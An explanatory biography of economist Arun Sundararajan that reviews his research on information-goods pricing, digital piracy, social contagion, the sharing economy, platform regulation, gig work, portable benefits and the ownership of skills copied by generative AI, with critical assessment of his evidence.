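# Arun Sundararajan: career, platform research, and views on AI and work

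## Training and research on digital goods and networks, 1993–2011

Arun Sundararajan is an economist of digital technology and the Harold Price Professor of Entrepreneurship at New York University's Stern School of Business. He first studied the pricing of software and other digital goods, reached a general readership in 2016 with his book *The Sharing Economy*, and now works mainly on artificial intelligence, intellectual property and the future of work.

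### Education and posts

Sundararajan earned a B.Tech. in electrical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras, in 1993. He then earned an M.S. in management science and a Ph.D. in business administration from the University of Rochester, according to NYU Stern's profile page, *Arun Sundararajan*. The contributor index of the Journal of Management Information Systems lists a 1997 article he wrote with Abraham Seidmann on competition among information-intensive service firms. The Stern profile doesn't give dates for his doctorate or his arrival at Stern. *Nonlinear pricing of information goods*, a working paper he first drafted in January 2002, lists a Stern address in its July 2003 version. He joined Stern after finishing the doctorate, so both had happened by then.

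Sundararajan was an associate professor and NEC Faculty Fellow around 2012, according to *Dr. Arun Sundararajan*, a One Globe Forum conference biography from that time. An undated biography on Platform.coop, a site about cooperatively owned online services, lists him as a full professor with the same fellowship. By 2016 he was Professor and Rosen Faculty Fellow, according to his World Government Summit biography. He now holds the Price chair and a professorship in technology, operations and statistics, and directs Stern's Fubon Center for Technology, Business and Innovation.

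### Flat fees and the cost of the meter

In his slides *Local Network Effects, Rationality and The Structure of Technology Networks*, Sundararajan said his research began with one question: "How does one optimally price IT-based products?" He listed three things that make this hard: an unusual cost structure, the threat of piracy and network effects.

An information good is a product made of data, such as software or an e-book, that is expensive to create but costs almost nothing to copy. Sellers therefore can't base its price on the cost of one more copy and have to consider what buyers will pay. Price discrimination means charging buyers different amounts according to what they are willing to pay or how much they use. A network effect is the change in a product's value to each user as more people use it. A messaging program, for example, is worthless to its only user. Network effects matter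 a great deal to platforms, which are digital services that connect separate groups, such as drivers and riders, and set the terms on which they deal. Each group gains when more people join the other.

Economists had already developed a theory of price discrimination by usage for electricity and long-distance telephone calls. Its standard result was that a monopolist should charge strictly by use, but many sellers of information goods did not. Internet providers charged households a flat monthly fee, the *Wall Street Journal* sold a year of unlimited online access, and Sprint had just dropped its per-megabyte charge for wireless web access. *Nonlinear Pricing of Information Goods* (Sundararajan, 2004) attributed this difference to the cost of metering usage. To charge by use, a seller has to record usage, send itemised bills and handle billing disputes, including unfounded ones. These costs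 are almost negligible for an electricity company compared with the cost of generating power, but they are the main costs that rise with use for a seller whose extra copies cost nothing.

In his model, a single seller faces customers of different types. A customer of type θ gets value U(q, θ) from using a quantity q. Higher types get more value from any given quantity and from each extra unit, but each type's value levels off at a ceiling v(θ). The seller knows how common each type is but cannot tell which type a given customer is. It can offer a metered menu of quantities and prices, with a metering cost C(q) for each customer who picks from it. It can also offer unlimited use for a flat fee T, with no metering cost, or offer customers both options.

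The main result is that adding a flat fee to a metered menu always raises profit if metering costs anything. Under the most profitable metered menu, the highest customer type pays some amount τ, leaving the seller τ − C after the metering cost C. If the seller adds a flat fee slightly below τ but above τ − C, the highest type switches because it gets unlimited use for less money. Some types just below it may switch too. The seller earned at most τ − C from each of these customers before, so it gains on everyone who switches, and its profit from the rest doesn't change.

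An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Metering costs $0.50 a unit, and there are two customers, who each take one offer. The light user values 2 units at $4 and wants no more. The heavy user values 2 units at $6 and 10 units at $20, and wants no more than 10.

| Scheme | Light user pays | Heavy user pays | Metering cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered bundles of 2 and 10 units | $4 | $18 | $6 | $16 |
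| Flat fee alone | does not buy | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Metered bundle of 2 units beside a flat fee | $4 | $18 | $1 | $21 |

The heavy user pays only $18 for unlimited use because the small bundle is also open to them. They could pay $4 for 2 units worth $6, for a surplus of $2. Unlimited use is worth $20, so any fee above $18 leaves less than $2, and the heavy user takes the small bundle instead. (At exactly $18 the two offers tie, and Sundararajan assumes that the customer picks the flat fee.) In the general model, the highest flat fee a customer will accept is v(θ) minus the surplus they would get from the metered menu. This ceiling rises with θ, which is why heavy users choose the flat fee and light users choose metered pricing.

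To keep the light user, the seller therefore gives up $2 of the heavy user's fee and earns $3 after metering costs. If metering were free, the two metered bundles would earn $22 and a flat fee would add nothing, which is the old textbook result. If metering cost more than $1 a unit, the seller would earn the most by dropping the light user and offering only the $20 flat fee.

Sundararajan also proved that, under fairly standard assumptions about how customer types are distributed, the best metered menu is the same whether or not the seller also offers the best flat fee, even though the heaviest users switch to the flat fee. A seller can therefore work out the menu first and then find the fee by solving a problem in one variable. No customer loses when the flat fee is introduced, because the old options remain available.

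Sundararajan advised firms to charge a low flat fee when entering young markets, where a few enthusiasts account for most of the usage, and to widen the metered options as the market matures and billing gets cheaper. The case for flat fees still holds if customers bear the metering costs, for example by having to track their own monthly use. The case is less clear under competition, because the model has only one seller, and Sundararajan acknowledged that rivals with identical information goods would push prices down towards cost. The word "always" also depends on the assumption that extra usage costs nothing to supply, so the proof does not hold as it stands where each unit has a real cost.

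### Why a seller might want weaker copy protection

*Managing Digital Piracy* (Sundararajan, 2004) treats the pirated copy as a free but inferior substitute for the legal one. Although anyone can copy a digital file perfectly, pirates in 2004 had to put up with slow downloads, decoy files that media companies had planted, and the risk of a lawsuit. A seller can make piracy even less attractive with digital rights management (DRM), meaning technical limits on copying or using a digital product. But these limits also affect paying customers, who may find that their music plays on only one device or that their e-book will not print. More protection thus lowers the quality of both versions, and the seller has to decide how much to use.

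Let v be the quality of the legal good and s the quality of the pirated good. A seller that charges everyone the same fee does best with the level of protection that makes the gap v − s widest. The customer who is just willing to buy compares paying for the legal good with getting the pirated one for free, so the fee cannot exceed what the quality gap is worth to that customer. The value of v matters to the seller only through its effect on this gap.

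A seller that can price discriminate earns the most by setting protection strictly below the level that maximises the quality gap between the legal and pirated versions. Part of its profit depends on that gap. Another part grows with the legal product's quality alone, because a better product widens the differences between what light and heavy users will pay, and a menu of prices captures some of those differences. If the seller starts at the widest gap and loosens protection slightly, both versions improve by about the same amount, so the gap hardly changes. The first part of profit stays about the same and the second part rises. At the most profitable level, a little more protection would still hurt the pirated copy more than the legal one.

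Sundararajan's example was Apple's iTunes, which let buyers burn songs to any number of CDs and play them on up to three computers. By mid-2004 it had an estimated 70% of the market for legal digital music, while the more restrictive MusicNet and Rhapsody had started badly. The case fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the iPod or something else Apple did well could also explain iTunes' market share. Sundararajan called it only a possible "instructive illustration".

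In the model, a seller's best response as hackers weaken a DRM system depends on how the system is engineered. If stronger settings are also harder to crack, the seller should tighten protection over time and cut prices. If each added layer is easier to crack than the last, the seller should loosen protection.

Piracy in this model can increase legal use. The seller has to leave every buyer at least as well off as a free pirated copy would, so it lowers its prices, and some people who couldn't buy at the monopoly price now buy the legal version. Buyers gain more than the seller loses. The long-run effect on society also depends on how much lower profits discourage new work, which the model does not cover. Sundararajan acknowledged this omission and suggested that money may not be the main motive for innovation in music, art and literature. That is plausible for some artists, but he offered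 no evidence for it.

### Influence or similarity

Studying network effects, the remaining item on the list, led him from theory to data. Friends tend to adopt the same products at around the same time. One explanation is influence, where people adopt a product because their friends have. Another is homophily, the tendency of people to befriend others like themselves, in which case two friends may buy the same phone without influencing each other. A firm needs to know which explanation applies because it affects how the firm should market the product. If influence drives adoption, the firm can win over a few well-connected people and let the product spread, but under homophily it does better to advertise to everyone with the right tastes.

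In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) tried to separate social influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to befriend each other. They had data on 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger, including 46 measures of each user's traits, behaviour and place in the network, such as how many sport, weather or finance pages the user read. They also had about five months of daily records showing who adopted Yahoo! Go, a mobile service launched in July 2007. On the surface, Go looked highly contagious. The share of adopters among an adopter's contacts was five times the share among a non-adopter's. Friends were also between 100% and 500% more likely to adopt within two days of each other than if adoption dates had been random.

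The researchers estimated each user's probability of having a friend who had already adopted Go, based on users' characteristics and behaviour up to a given day. They paired each user who had such a friend with a user who had a similar estimated probability but no such friend, then compared how many in each group adopted Go. They repeated the matching by day, week and fortnight throughout the period because tastes and habits change. As a benchmark, they also paired users at random, an approach similar to that of earlier studies.

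With random pairs, having at least one adopter friend seemed to make a user 9 times as likely to adopt in the first fortnight, compared with about 3 times with matched pairs. For users with four or more adopter friends, the random-pair estimate was 7 times the matched one. Aral and colleagues summarised this as an overestimate of 300–700%. Judging by the ratios, this seems to mean that the older methods gave estimates three to seven times the matched ones, which is an excess of 200–600%. The researchers attributed just over half of the adoption among users with adopter friends to homophily, leaving at most 49.8% for influence.

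The error was worst early on because the first adopters were unusually alike. This is also when marketers most want to know whether a product is spreading by itself. Random pairing also made each additional friend who had adopted the product seem more persuasive than the one before, whereas in the matched data the effect of each additional friend stayed constant or shrank.

The 2009 estimate by Aral and colleagues is an upper bound because matching removes only the similarity that the data record, along with whatever happens to go with it. If two friends share a taste that page-view counts don't reveal, or see the same advertisement, the method attributes the result to influence. The statisticians Shalizi and Thomas made this point more generally. According to *Beyond Contagion*, they argued that observation alone cannot distinguish hidden similarity from contagion without outside assumptions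 about what causes what. Later work suggests that this problem matters in practice. In *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020) inferred people's preferences from their past adoptions and matched on those. This lowered their estimate of peer influence significantly further than matching on observable characteristics did. Because they studied a different network, their result doesn't give a corrected figure for Yahoo, but it supports the 2009 study's finding that earlier methods overstated influence and suggests that the study's own estimate may still be too high. The 2009 paper became a standard reference, with 962 citations in the Scopus database.

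Yahoo! Go was no more useful to people whose friends also had it, so the study measured influence rather than a strict network effect. Sundararajan had modelled network effects in the strict sense in *Local network effects and complex network structure*, a theoretical paper he drafted in 2004 and published in 2007. Users of a messaging program, for example, care whether their own friends join but hardly care about the total number of users. In the model, each person knows their own friends but has only a rough statistical idea of the rest of the network. They adopt the product if they value it above a threshold that depends on how many friends they have. Several outcomes can be stable, and everyone is best off in the one where any given friend is most likely to adopt. The model assumes that a person's number of friends gives no information about how many friends those friends have. This excludes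 some tightly clustered networks, which limits how well the model applies to friendships. Also in 2007, he became director of Stern's doctoral programme in information systems, a post he still held at the time of his World Government Summit biography. From 2010 to 2012 he was a fellow of the Indian School of Business and, according to One Globe Forum, co-directed its Identity Initiative, in which several institutions studied the effects of UID, the national programme to give each resident a digital identity number. He wrote about UID for the Indian business newspaper *Mint* in 2010 and 2011.

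## The sharing economy and the future of employment, 2012–2019

In October 2012 Sundararajan published an article in *Wired* called *Why the Government Doesn't Need To Regulate the Sharing Economy*. "Sharing economy" was the popular name for services such as Airbnb, through which people rent rooms or homes to travellers, and Lyft, through which car owners sell rides. Most of his earlier research had dealt with digital goods, which he thought had prepared the way for these services.

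In written testimony to the Small Business Committee of the US House of Representatives, *Peer-to-Peer Businesses and the Sharing (Collaborative) Economy*, Sundararajan (2014) argued that consumers first got used to exchanging things with each other online and to renting music and other digital content instead of owning it. Meanwhile, software had started doing work that laws and trade bodies used to do. eBay's feedback scores let strangers trade without meeting, and the DRM on iTunes and Kindle, a technology he had modelled ten years earlier, was in effect taking over part of copyright law. Once millions of people carried phones with GPS, the same methods could work for a spare room or an empty car seat.

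### The argument of the book

Sundararajan (2016) began *The Sharing Economy* from the point that what is new about giving someone a ride or putting up a guest is doing it for a stranger, for money. He called the resulting system crowd-based capitalism, an economy in which many individuals supply goods, labour and capital through platforms, in place of large firms with employees. He also kept the looser term "sharing economy" because it "maximizes the number of people who seem to get what I'm talking ..." (quoted in strategy+business' *Share and Share Alike*, 2016).

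Sundararajan's argument begins with trust. Before getting into a stranger's car, a passenger wants to know whether the driver is who he says he is, means no harm and can drive. In *The Collaborative Economy*, a paper for the European Parliament that restates much of the book, Sundararajan (2017) listed the cues people use to judge this online. They include past dealings with the person, reviews, the platform's brand, links to social media profiles and checks of government identity documents. Reviews go back to eBay in 1995, but social profiles and identity checks became available at scale only much later. He thought this helped explain why online trade began with parcels, where a bad deal does little harm, and only later expanded to rides and lodging.

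Sundararajan then argued that crowds can now do what only firms used to do. Travellers in a strange city once relied on a hotel chain's name, but if a platform supplies the brand, the payment system and the trust, individuals can supply the rooms. He expected this to put idle property to use and give buyers more variety, with network effects favouring the biggest platforms. To show the scale, he noted that over 2 million people stayed in an Airbnb on the last night of 2016, while the largest hotel chain, Marriott-Starwood, had 1.1 million rooms. The comparison somewhat overstates Airbnb's relative size because it compares guests with rooms and uses one of the busiest nights of the year.

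Almost half of paid US workers were self-employed in 1900, but less than 15% were in 1960. The full-time job with a large company is therefore fairly recent, and Sundararajan argued that it could prove temporary. This history shows that an economy can run on self-employment, but it is not a reason to expect a return to it. Many of the self-employed in 1900 were farmers, and platforms were not going to bring back small farms. Any reason to expect a return has to come from how the platforms themselves work, which varies considerably. Airbnb hosts set their own prices and decide what to offer, whereas Uber sets the fares, which makes its drivers look less like the small entrepreneurs in his book.

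If employment shrinks, fewer workers will have the protections that come with it. In the US, employers often provide health insurance, paid leave and pension contributions, and a person who works through several platforms has no employer to provide them. Sundararajan concluded that these protections should be tied to the worker instead of the job.

Reviewers thought he had made the change sound too pleasant. The magazine strategy+business called his picture "rosy". Christopher May found the book rich in interesting historical detail but argued that it obscured what the shift would do to workers, including the risk of more insecurity and inequality. Sundararajan's answer on inequality rested partly on a study of rented cars.

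### Who gains when people rent out their cars

In his 2014 testimony, Sundararajan had said that the effect of peer-to-peer rental on car sales was unclear, because it could lead some people to buy cars and others to give them up. In a made-up example, a car costs $300 a month to keep but is worth only $250 a month to one driver, so she doesn't buy one. If she could earn $80 a month by renting it out, after wear and fees, she would buy one. Her neighbour owns a car but drives it only two days a month, so he sells it once he can rent hers. The overall effect depends on which kind of person is more common, and that can't be worked out from theory alone.

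In *Peer-to-Peer Rental Markets in the Sharing Economy*, Fraiberger and Sundararajan (2015) tried to settle this with a model and data. Consumers in the model differ in how much they care about price and how much they use a car. They can buy cars, sell them second-hand, rent them from others or rent out their own, and a car may wear out faster the more people drive it. The researchers solved for the stationary equilibrium, the state in which the overall pattern of owning and renting no longer changes. They calibrated the model to fit US car industry data and two years of transactions from Getaround, a large peer-to-peer car rental platform. Finally, they compared the results of varying how many people had access to such a platform and how hard it was to find a match.

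Renting replaced a significant amount of ownership, and used-car prices fell. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, rose. The changes were much larger for people with below-median incomes, who also supplied most of the rental cars. Fraiberger and Sundararajan concluded that this group would get a disproportionate share of the eventual gains. Some would get access to a car for the first time, some would drive a better one, and some could afford to buy one because of the rental income.

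These gains are estimates of what could happen, based on simulating a wider market than the one that existed. The result is plausible for cars, since the cost of ownership is a bigger obstacle for people with less money. It gives much weaker support to the general claim Sundararajan drew from it in 2017, that the sharing economy would help lower-income consumers disproportionately "across almost every measure". The study covers people as drivers and owners of cars, but not people who sell their labour through a platform or people who lose customers to them.

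He also connected the finding to Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality persists because capital earns more than the economy grows, while wages only keep pace with growth. If two million Airbnb hosts own property that would otherwise belong to a hotel company's shareholders, more people earn the higher return. Sundararajan used Piketty's word "renters" for people who live by their labour, but in the passage he quoted it means people who live off capital. The argument works best for hosts and small lenders. An Uber driver owns a car that loses value and earns mostly by driving it. People without a spare room can't earn money by letting one, and the platform's shares belong to its investors.

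### Sharing regulation with the platforms

Many of these services broke existing rules, or at least fitted them badly. Sundararajan thought that hotel rules, for example, would drive out people who let a bedroom four weekends a year. With Molly Cohen, then a fellow at NYU, he proposed giving platforms part of the job of regulation. In *Self-Regulation and Innovation in the Peer-to-Peer Sharing Economy* (2015), they insisted that this was not deregulation, because someone would still make and enforce rules.

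Cohen and Sundararajan based their case on the reasons a market needs rules. One reason is that a buyer or seller may know too little. A taxi passenger can't judge a driver's record or the right fare, so cities screened drivers and installed meters. A platform can do both, and has an incentive to, because frightened passengers don't book. Rules may also be needed when a transaction harms a third person, such as the neighbour of a noisy Airbnb guest or a motorist stuck behind extra taxis. Neither the buyer nor the seller has much reason to prevent that harm, and Cohen and Sundararajan accepted that someone other than the platform may have to step in. For noise, they suggested homeowners' associations, which already make rules for their buildings, though they worried that some would ban short lets outright.

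They took their evidence from self-regulatory organisations, private bodies that police an industry:

- The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, worked with the government's regulator on a badly run plant near the start of its history, and several top executives lost their jobs.
- Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme from the late 1980s, had no explicit sanctions. Its members reduced their environmental harm more slowly than firms outside it.
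- US cotton merchants keep to private trade rules largely because a bad reputation would ruin them.

Cohen and Sundararajan concluded that the threat of expulsion works only if members would lose more by being expelled than they gain by misbehaving. Uber loses almost nothing when it cuts off a driver, while a full-time driver loses significant income. They admitted that the same threat is weaker for someone who lets a flat once a year.

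One objection to letting platforms police themselves is that they have reasons to do it badly. In 2014 Sundararajan had argued that platforms' interests were "well aligned" with safe trade because their revenue grows with the volume of trade, but this also gives them a reason to tolerate illegal listings that nobody complains about. Cohen and Sundararajan noted that self-regulators can be opaque and can serve their members at the public's expense, and they asked for government oversight. By 2017 Sundararajan had identified cases where platforms' interests diverge from the public's. Uber has little reason to take into account the congestion it adds. Wheelchair-accessible cars may also earn less than ordinary ones, so he said that government should keep setting a minimum number of them.

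The harder problem is who checks the platform. In the nuclear case, an outside body backed by a public regulator inspected each operator. Uber policing its drivers is closer to a power company inspecting its own staff. Sundararajan's remedy was what he called data-driven delegation, in which the platform keeps its data and enforces the rule, as Airbnb did with limits on letting in London and Amsterdam, and officials verify compliance through audits or by sending queries to its systems. This protects users' privacy and would suit tax collection well, but officials have to trust the answers they receive. In March 2017, a month after his paper appeared, *The New York Times* reported that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch illegal rides and show them cars that didn't exist. Ryan Calo and Alex Rosenblat argued more broadly in *The Taking Economy*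 (2017) that Uber's control of information gives it power over the people who use it. This is a difficulty for data-driven delegation, which leaves the information with the platform.

### Public roles and company ties

Sundararajan's 2014 testimony was more cautious than some accounts of it. He wrote that peer-to-peer business was "likely" to raise growth and welfare, and that it was too early for robust empirical conclusions. The news agency AFP omitted "likely" when it quoted the forecast, in an extract reproduced in NYU Stern's *Prof. Arun Sundararajan's congressional testimony on the sharing economy is cited* (2015).

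At a panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Advisory Committee in December 2014, Sundararajan advised Congress to "wait and see what the market actually provides" and then to keep its intervention "surgical", according to NYU Stern's *Professor Arun Sundararajan Speaks About Regulation of the Sharing Economy* (2014). Representatives Eric Swalwell, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, created a Sharing Economy Caucus to teach colleagues about the sector. POPVOX's *Lawmaker Profile* dates it to Swalwell's second term, which began in January 2015. Sundararajan gave a framing talk on platform power and regulation at a workshop of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. In November 2016 he addressed a European Parliament workshop by video link from New York, where his call to rethink Europe's social system was among the most discussed contributions,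 according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament consultation on collaborative economy*.

Most of the advisory posts listed in his biographies were with public or non-profit bodies, including the cities of New York and Seoul, the National League of Cities and OuiShare, a network of sharing-economy enthusiasts. His World Government Summit biography also lists a commercial post with Cisco Systems, the network equipment maker, and a later biography in the magazine Worth lists one with the Female Founders Fund, a venture capital firm. Yahoo!, Microsoft, Google and IBM had supported his research, according to platform.coop.

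None of these biographies lists Uber, Lyft or Airbnb as a company he advised, but Worth says he worked with unnamed technology companies on "strategy and regulation". He also had research ties to the industry. Getaround supplied the data for the car study, and in 2016 he published an article on digital trust with Frédéric Mazzella, the founder of the French ride-sharing company BlaBlaCar. Readers of his advice on regulating platforms should know about these ties, though they don't make his arguments wrong.

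### Has employment ended?

In 2017 Sundararajan wrote that the share of the US and EU workforce not employed full-time was growing rapidly and might pass 50% "over the coming decades". His main American evidence was a survey by the economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger, who estimated that the share of US workers in "alternative work arrangements" rose from 10.1% in February 2005 to 15.8% in late 2015. He took this and similar estimates to mean that freelance work accounted for almost all net job growth in that decade.

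Even at face value, the figures didn't quite show that. Katz and Krueger's category includes temps, on-call workers and people whom contract firms send to clients, and many of them have an employer. For Europe, Sundararajan cited a McKinsey estimate that 25–31% of the workforce in four countries earned independent income, but that total includes anyone who earned any part of their income that way, such as a salaried nurse who sells a few things online.

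Katz and Krueger later revised their estimate in *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (2019). After comparing their survey with government surveys and tax records, they concluded that the true rise was probably one or two percentage points rather than nearly six. They had conducted the 2015 survey while the labour market was still recovering from the recession, and its sample differed from the government's.

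The Bureau of Labor Statistics found almost no change in the share of US workers who were independent contractors, which was 7.4% in 2005, 6.9% in 2017 and 7.4% (11.9 million people) in July 2023. The bureau estimated that 1.0% of workers in 2017 found work and were paid for it through an app or website.

These surveys miss side work because they count contractors only by their main job. Using tax records, which include side work, Collins, Garin and colleagues found in *Is Gig Work Replacing Traditional Employment?* (2019) that the share of the workforce with some contractor-type income rose by 1.9 percentage points between 2000 and 2016. More than half of the increase came after 2013, and almost all of that came from gig work, meaning work paid by the task and found through a platform. But most of these gig workers were supplementing other income.

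Platforms spread quickly, mainly as a source of second income. Sundararajan's forecast covered "the coming decades", so it could not be proved wrong by 2023, but the steep rise on which he based it mostly disappeared when the researchers who had reported the rise re-examined it.

### Schor's criticism and the cooperative alternative

The sociologist Juliet Schor asked who does this extra work. In *Does the Sharing Economy Increase Inequality Within the Eighty Percent?* (2017), she drew on interviews with people who earned money through Airbnb, TaskRabbit and a car rental platform. Many had degrees and good full-time jobs. Some now cleaned or ran errands for money, work that people with less education had traditionally done. Schor argued that platforms could therefore shift income upwards within the bottom 80% of earners, even if they took nothing from the richest.

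This is close to the opposite of what Sundararajan expected. Interviews with a small group can't show how common the pattern is, and the car study has far more data. But Schor examined competition between workers, which the car study leaves out. In *After the Gig* (2020), she added that workers' experience depends heavily on how much they need the money. People with another income could turn down bad jobs and often liked the work, while those who relied on it to pay the rent had a much harder time. I find no conflict between that and the tax data, and it suggests that averages over all platform workers will hide the people in most trouble.

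Schor saw promise in worker-owned platforms, and a movement had formed around that idea. Trebor Scholz, a scholar at the New School in New York, named it "platform cooperativism" in 2014. Its supporters want drivers, cleaners or photographers to own the service they use to find work, elect its managers and share its profits. Stocksy, a stock photography site owned by its photographers, is one example.

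Sundararajan took part in the movement's discussions but didn't join its cause. In 2014 he testified to Congress that platforms are "typically not organized like food cooperatives or farmer collectives" and rest on free enterprise and trade for profit. When he wrote about spreading ownership, he usually meant ownership of the car or the room, but he discussed ownership of the platform itself in a chapter for *Ours to Hack and to Own*, a collection that Scholz edited with Nathan Schneider. He argued there that worker cooperatives do best where members contribute similar amounts, outside competition is weak and technology doesn't require frequent new investment. Taxi driving meets the first condition fairly well but fails the others wherever a cooperative has to compete with Uber, which could spend investors' money on attracting drivers and passengers until network effects took hold. He was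 more hopeful about ordinary companies giving their providers shares. In later work he applied the idea of ownership to skills captured by AI.

### Portable benefits

Portable benefits are insurance, leave or pension rights that stay with a worker who changes employer or platform. Sundararajan's model for the US was the 401(k) retirement account, which the worker and the company both fund and the government supports with a tax break. He wanted similar accounts for other parts of the safety net. He also pointed to the "hour bank" of the building trades, where contributions from a series of contractors add up to one worker's benefits. He thought a minimum hourly wage would not work if one platform had to pay it, because a driver can be logged in to several at once.

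He rejected a universal basic income. He argued that governments should decide how tax money is spent and fund the programmes that do the most good, instead of only collecting and transferring it. He also thought it too expensive. Paying €1,000 a month to every working-age person in Germany would cost over half a trillion euros a year, close to 15% of GDP by his estimate. He didn't accept the common objection that people would stop working. In an experiment in Dauphin, Manitoba, in the 1970s, the number of people seeking paid work fell by between 1% and 5%, depending on the group.

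He also asked governments to remove a legal obstacle in the US, where a court may treat a company's benefits for contractors as a sign that they are employees. Several states have since acted. Under a 2023 Utah law, voluntary contributions to a portable plan don't count as evidence of employment, and Alabama and Tennessee passed laws on portable benefits in 2025. As of 2026, portable benefits in the US remain largely voluntary and vary by state, well short of the universal coverage he had endorsed.

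The European Union has given more weight than Sundararajan did to employment status, which he considered a distraction. Its 2024 directive on platform work requires member states to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts indicate control by the platform, unless the company proves otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law.

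## Automation, generative AI and the ownership of human skills, 2017–2026

Portable benefits help people who change jobs, but only if other jobs are available. From 2017, Sundararajan wrote more about what would happen when machines took over whole occupations. After the release of ChatGPT, he also asked whether people could keep earning from skills that AI had learned from them.

### From gig work to automation

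In October 2016, in *Invest in Technology With Social Benefits*, Sundararajan (2016) asked governments to favour AI that expands what people can do over AI that replaces them. He wanted schools to teach less science and engineering and more design and entrepreneurship, but he proposed nothing for adults in mid-career. The earliest known version of his proposal for them appeared in June 2017 in *The Future of Work* (Sundararajan, 2017), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. He called for "new university-like institutions" to take people from one career to another, and wanted governments to lead in creating them.

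He thought platform work made the need more urgent, and gave his reasons in *Crowd-Based Capitalism, Digital Automation, and the Future of Work* (Sundararajan, 2018). A company can drop a contractor more easily than an employee, so it can replace contractors as soon as a machine can do their work well enough. To hand work to strangers on a platform, it must first divide the work into separate, well-defined tasks, which are easier to automate. Contractors in the US also lack employees' legal right to bargain collectively, so the threat of automation pushes their pay down further.

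His remaining reason concerns jobs that machines only partly take over. Automation makes the product cheaper, so the firm may sell more of it and then need more of the remaining human work. Sundararajan thought this would help less where firms had split the job up, presumably because a contractor hired for the automated task can't move to the remaining work as an employee can.

All this requires firms to break up jobs on a large scale first, and survey and tax data on gig work show little sign that they did. Generative AI entered salaried office work without that step.

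Sundararajan expected a great many people to have to change occupation, but he did not predict mass unemployment. Farming's share of US workers fell from 41% in 1900 to under 2% in 2000, and new industries took up the labour. By June 2019, he was forecasting a workforce upheaval unprecedented in scale and pace in *We Can Do Better than Universal Basic Income* (Sundararajan, 2019).

His first answer, from his book, was that people should own capital as well as sell labour. A law associate might become a tiny law firm with AI research tools, and a driver might own a few self-driving cars. He acknowledged that this might not happen. Cities would restrict self-driving cars at first, and a platform's software could prove compliance with each city's rules better than a private owner could, so Uber and Lyft might end up owning the cars.

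Sundararajan also thought new colleges were needed, and he didn't expect the market to build them. He cited the Morrill Land-Grant Act of 1862 as a precedent. That federal subsidy to the states produced more than 100 universities, including Cornell and MIT.

### A university for the middle of a career

Sundararajan set out the fullest version of the plan in Brookings' *Workforce capacity development and occupational transitions with dignity*, which EntreWorks (2025), a workforce policy newsletter, described as new in early May 2025. He separated workers who change occupation within their organisation from those who have to leave it. An employer can retrain the first group for a known job among known colleagues. The second group needs a new employer or new clients as well as a new skill. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, from around spring 2023, he estimated that 80–90% of occupational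 changes would also mean changing organisation, but he gave no source.

Sundararajan chose the university as his model because it gives students much more than courses, and he thought these other benefits led them into a first career.

| What a university provides | The mid-career version |
|---|---|
| Clubs and other ways to explore careers | Help in finding a suitable occupation before training starts |
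| Older students as mentors | Mentors who have made the same switch |
| Friends who become a professional network | Organised introductions in the new field |
| A degree that employers recognise | A shorter credential with a respected name |
| Placement services | Placement services |

He would add lessons in working independently, such as how to calculate take-home pay from a posted hourly rate after tax and commission. The programme would have to be much shorter than a degree. One of his examples was Laboratoria, a six-month course in South America that trains women, typically from domestic work or construction, as programmers and data scientists. He also wanted people to see the programme as an achievement, like college, rather than a remedy for failure.

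Reasonable evidence supports the bundle. In 2022 Lawrence Katz, the economist whose gig-work estimate Sundararajan had relied on, and three colleagues reviewed randomised trials of US training programmes. Programmes that combined training for a particular industry with personal support and links to employers produced large and lasting rises in earnings. But these programmes served low-wage workers and screened applicants first, so the results may not apply to a 50-year-old accountant.

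The comparison with universities is weaker evidence because universities select their students, and some graduates would have succeeded anyway. Most students are also young and have no family to support. Sundararajan based his claim that peer mentors work far better than senior coaches on his own ongoing research, and he gave no figures.

He did not estimate the system's cost either. He also proposed federal financing to help homeowners who owe more than their house is worth, because they find it hard to move for a new job. He disclosed that Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage company, had funded earlier research behind some of the findings.

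### The argument about copied skills

Retraining benefits people only if they can keep earning from what they learn. In 2023 Sundararajan began to argue that generative AI threatened this, first in a World Economic Forum interview, *Who owns the song you wrote with AI?*, and then in a November paper with the corporate lawyer Giuseppina D'Auria, *Rethinking Intellectual Property Law in an Era of Generative AI* (D'Auria and Sundararajan, 2023). He discussed remedies for workers in general in an Aspen Institute essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Human Intellectual Autonomy and the Future of Work*, which NYU Stern posted on 29 August 2024 (Sundararajan, 2024).

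Human capital means the skills and know-how a person has built up and can earn from. His argument about it runs as follows:

1. A record of someone's work can train a system that copies how that person works, as well as what they made.
2. Whoever holds the record can use the copy without the person, who then loses some of the return on the skill.
3. People spend years on a skill because they expect that return. If it shrinks, they will invest less in skills, and society will be worse off.
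4. The law should therefore give people some ownership of the way they work.

In the interview, he gave the example of an executive in business development, the job of finding and winning clients. When such an executive left, the company used to keep their emails but lose their know-how. Now it can train a system on those emails, including the order of messages and calls that led to a sale, and keep a working copy of the know-how too.

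Suppose, with invented numbers, that she earns the firm $1 million a year and an ordinary replacement would earn it $600,000. The firm should be willing to pay her up to $400,000 more than the replacement. If the replacement could earn the firm $850,000 using a system trained on her emails, the maximum premium falls to $150,000.

A rival firm with no such system would still pay her the full premium, so one copy does her limited harm. She loses more if the copy wins clients she would have taken with her, or if every employer she joins makes another copy. The danger therefore depends on how common such copying becomes, and Sundararajan offered no evidence on that.

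He had been less worried in his interview with The Innovator, where he called AI copies of employees "static twins" and a short-term fix, because no company wants a colleague with last year's knowledge. The two views are only partly consistent, since a sales method may stay useful for years and a company can update its system with the emails of its remaining staff. Those staff are therefore valuable as a source of data, but that doesn't help the executive who has left.

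Musicians face a similar problem, though Sundararajan told the World Economic Forum that famous ones were in little danger. A star can disown an imitation, and listeners who want the star will lose interest in it. A little-known band that is just starting to do well on Spotify has only its sound to set it apart. If someone floods the service with hundreds of songs in that sound, listeners may never learn whose it was, and the band may never build the reputation that would have protected it.

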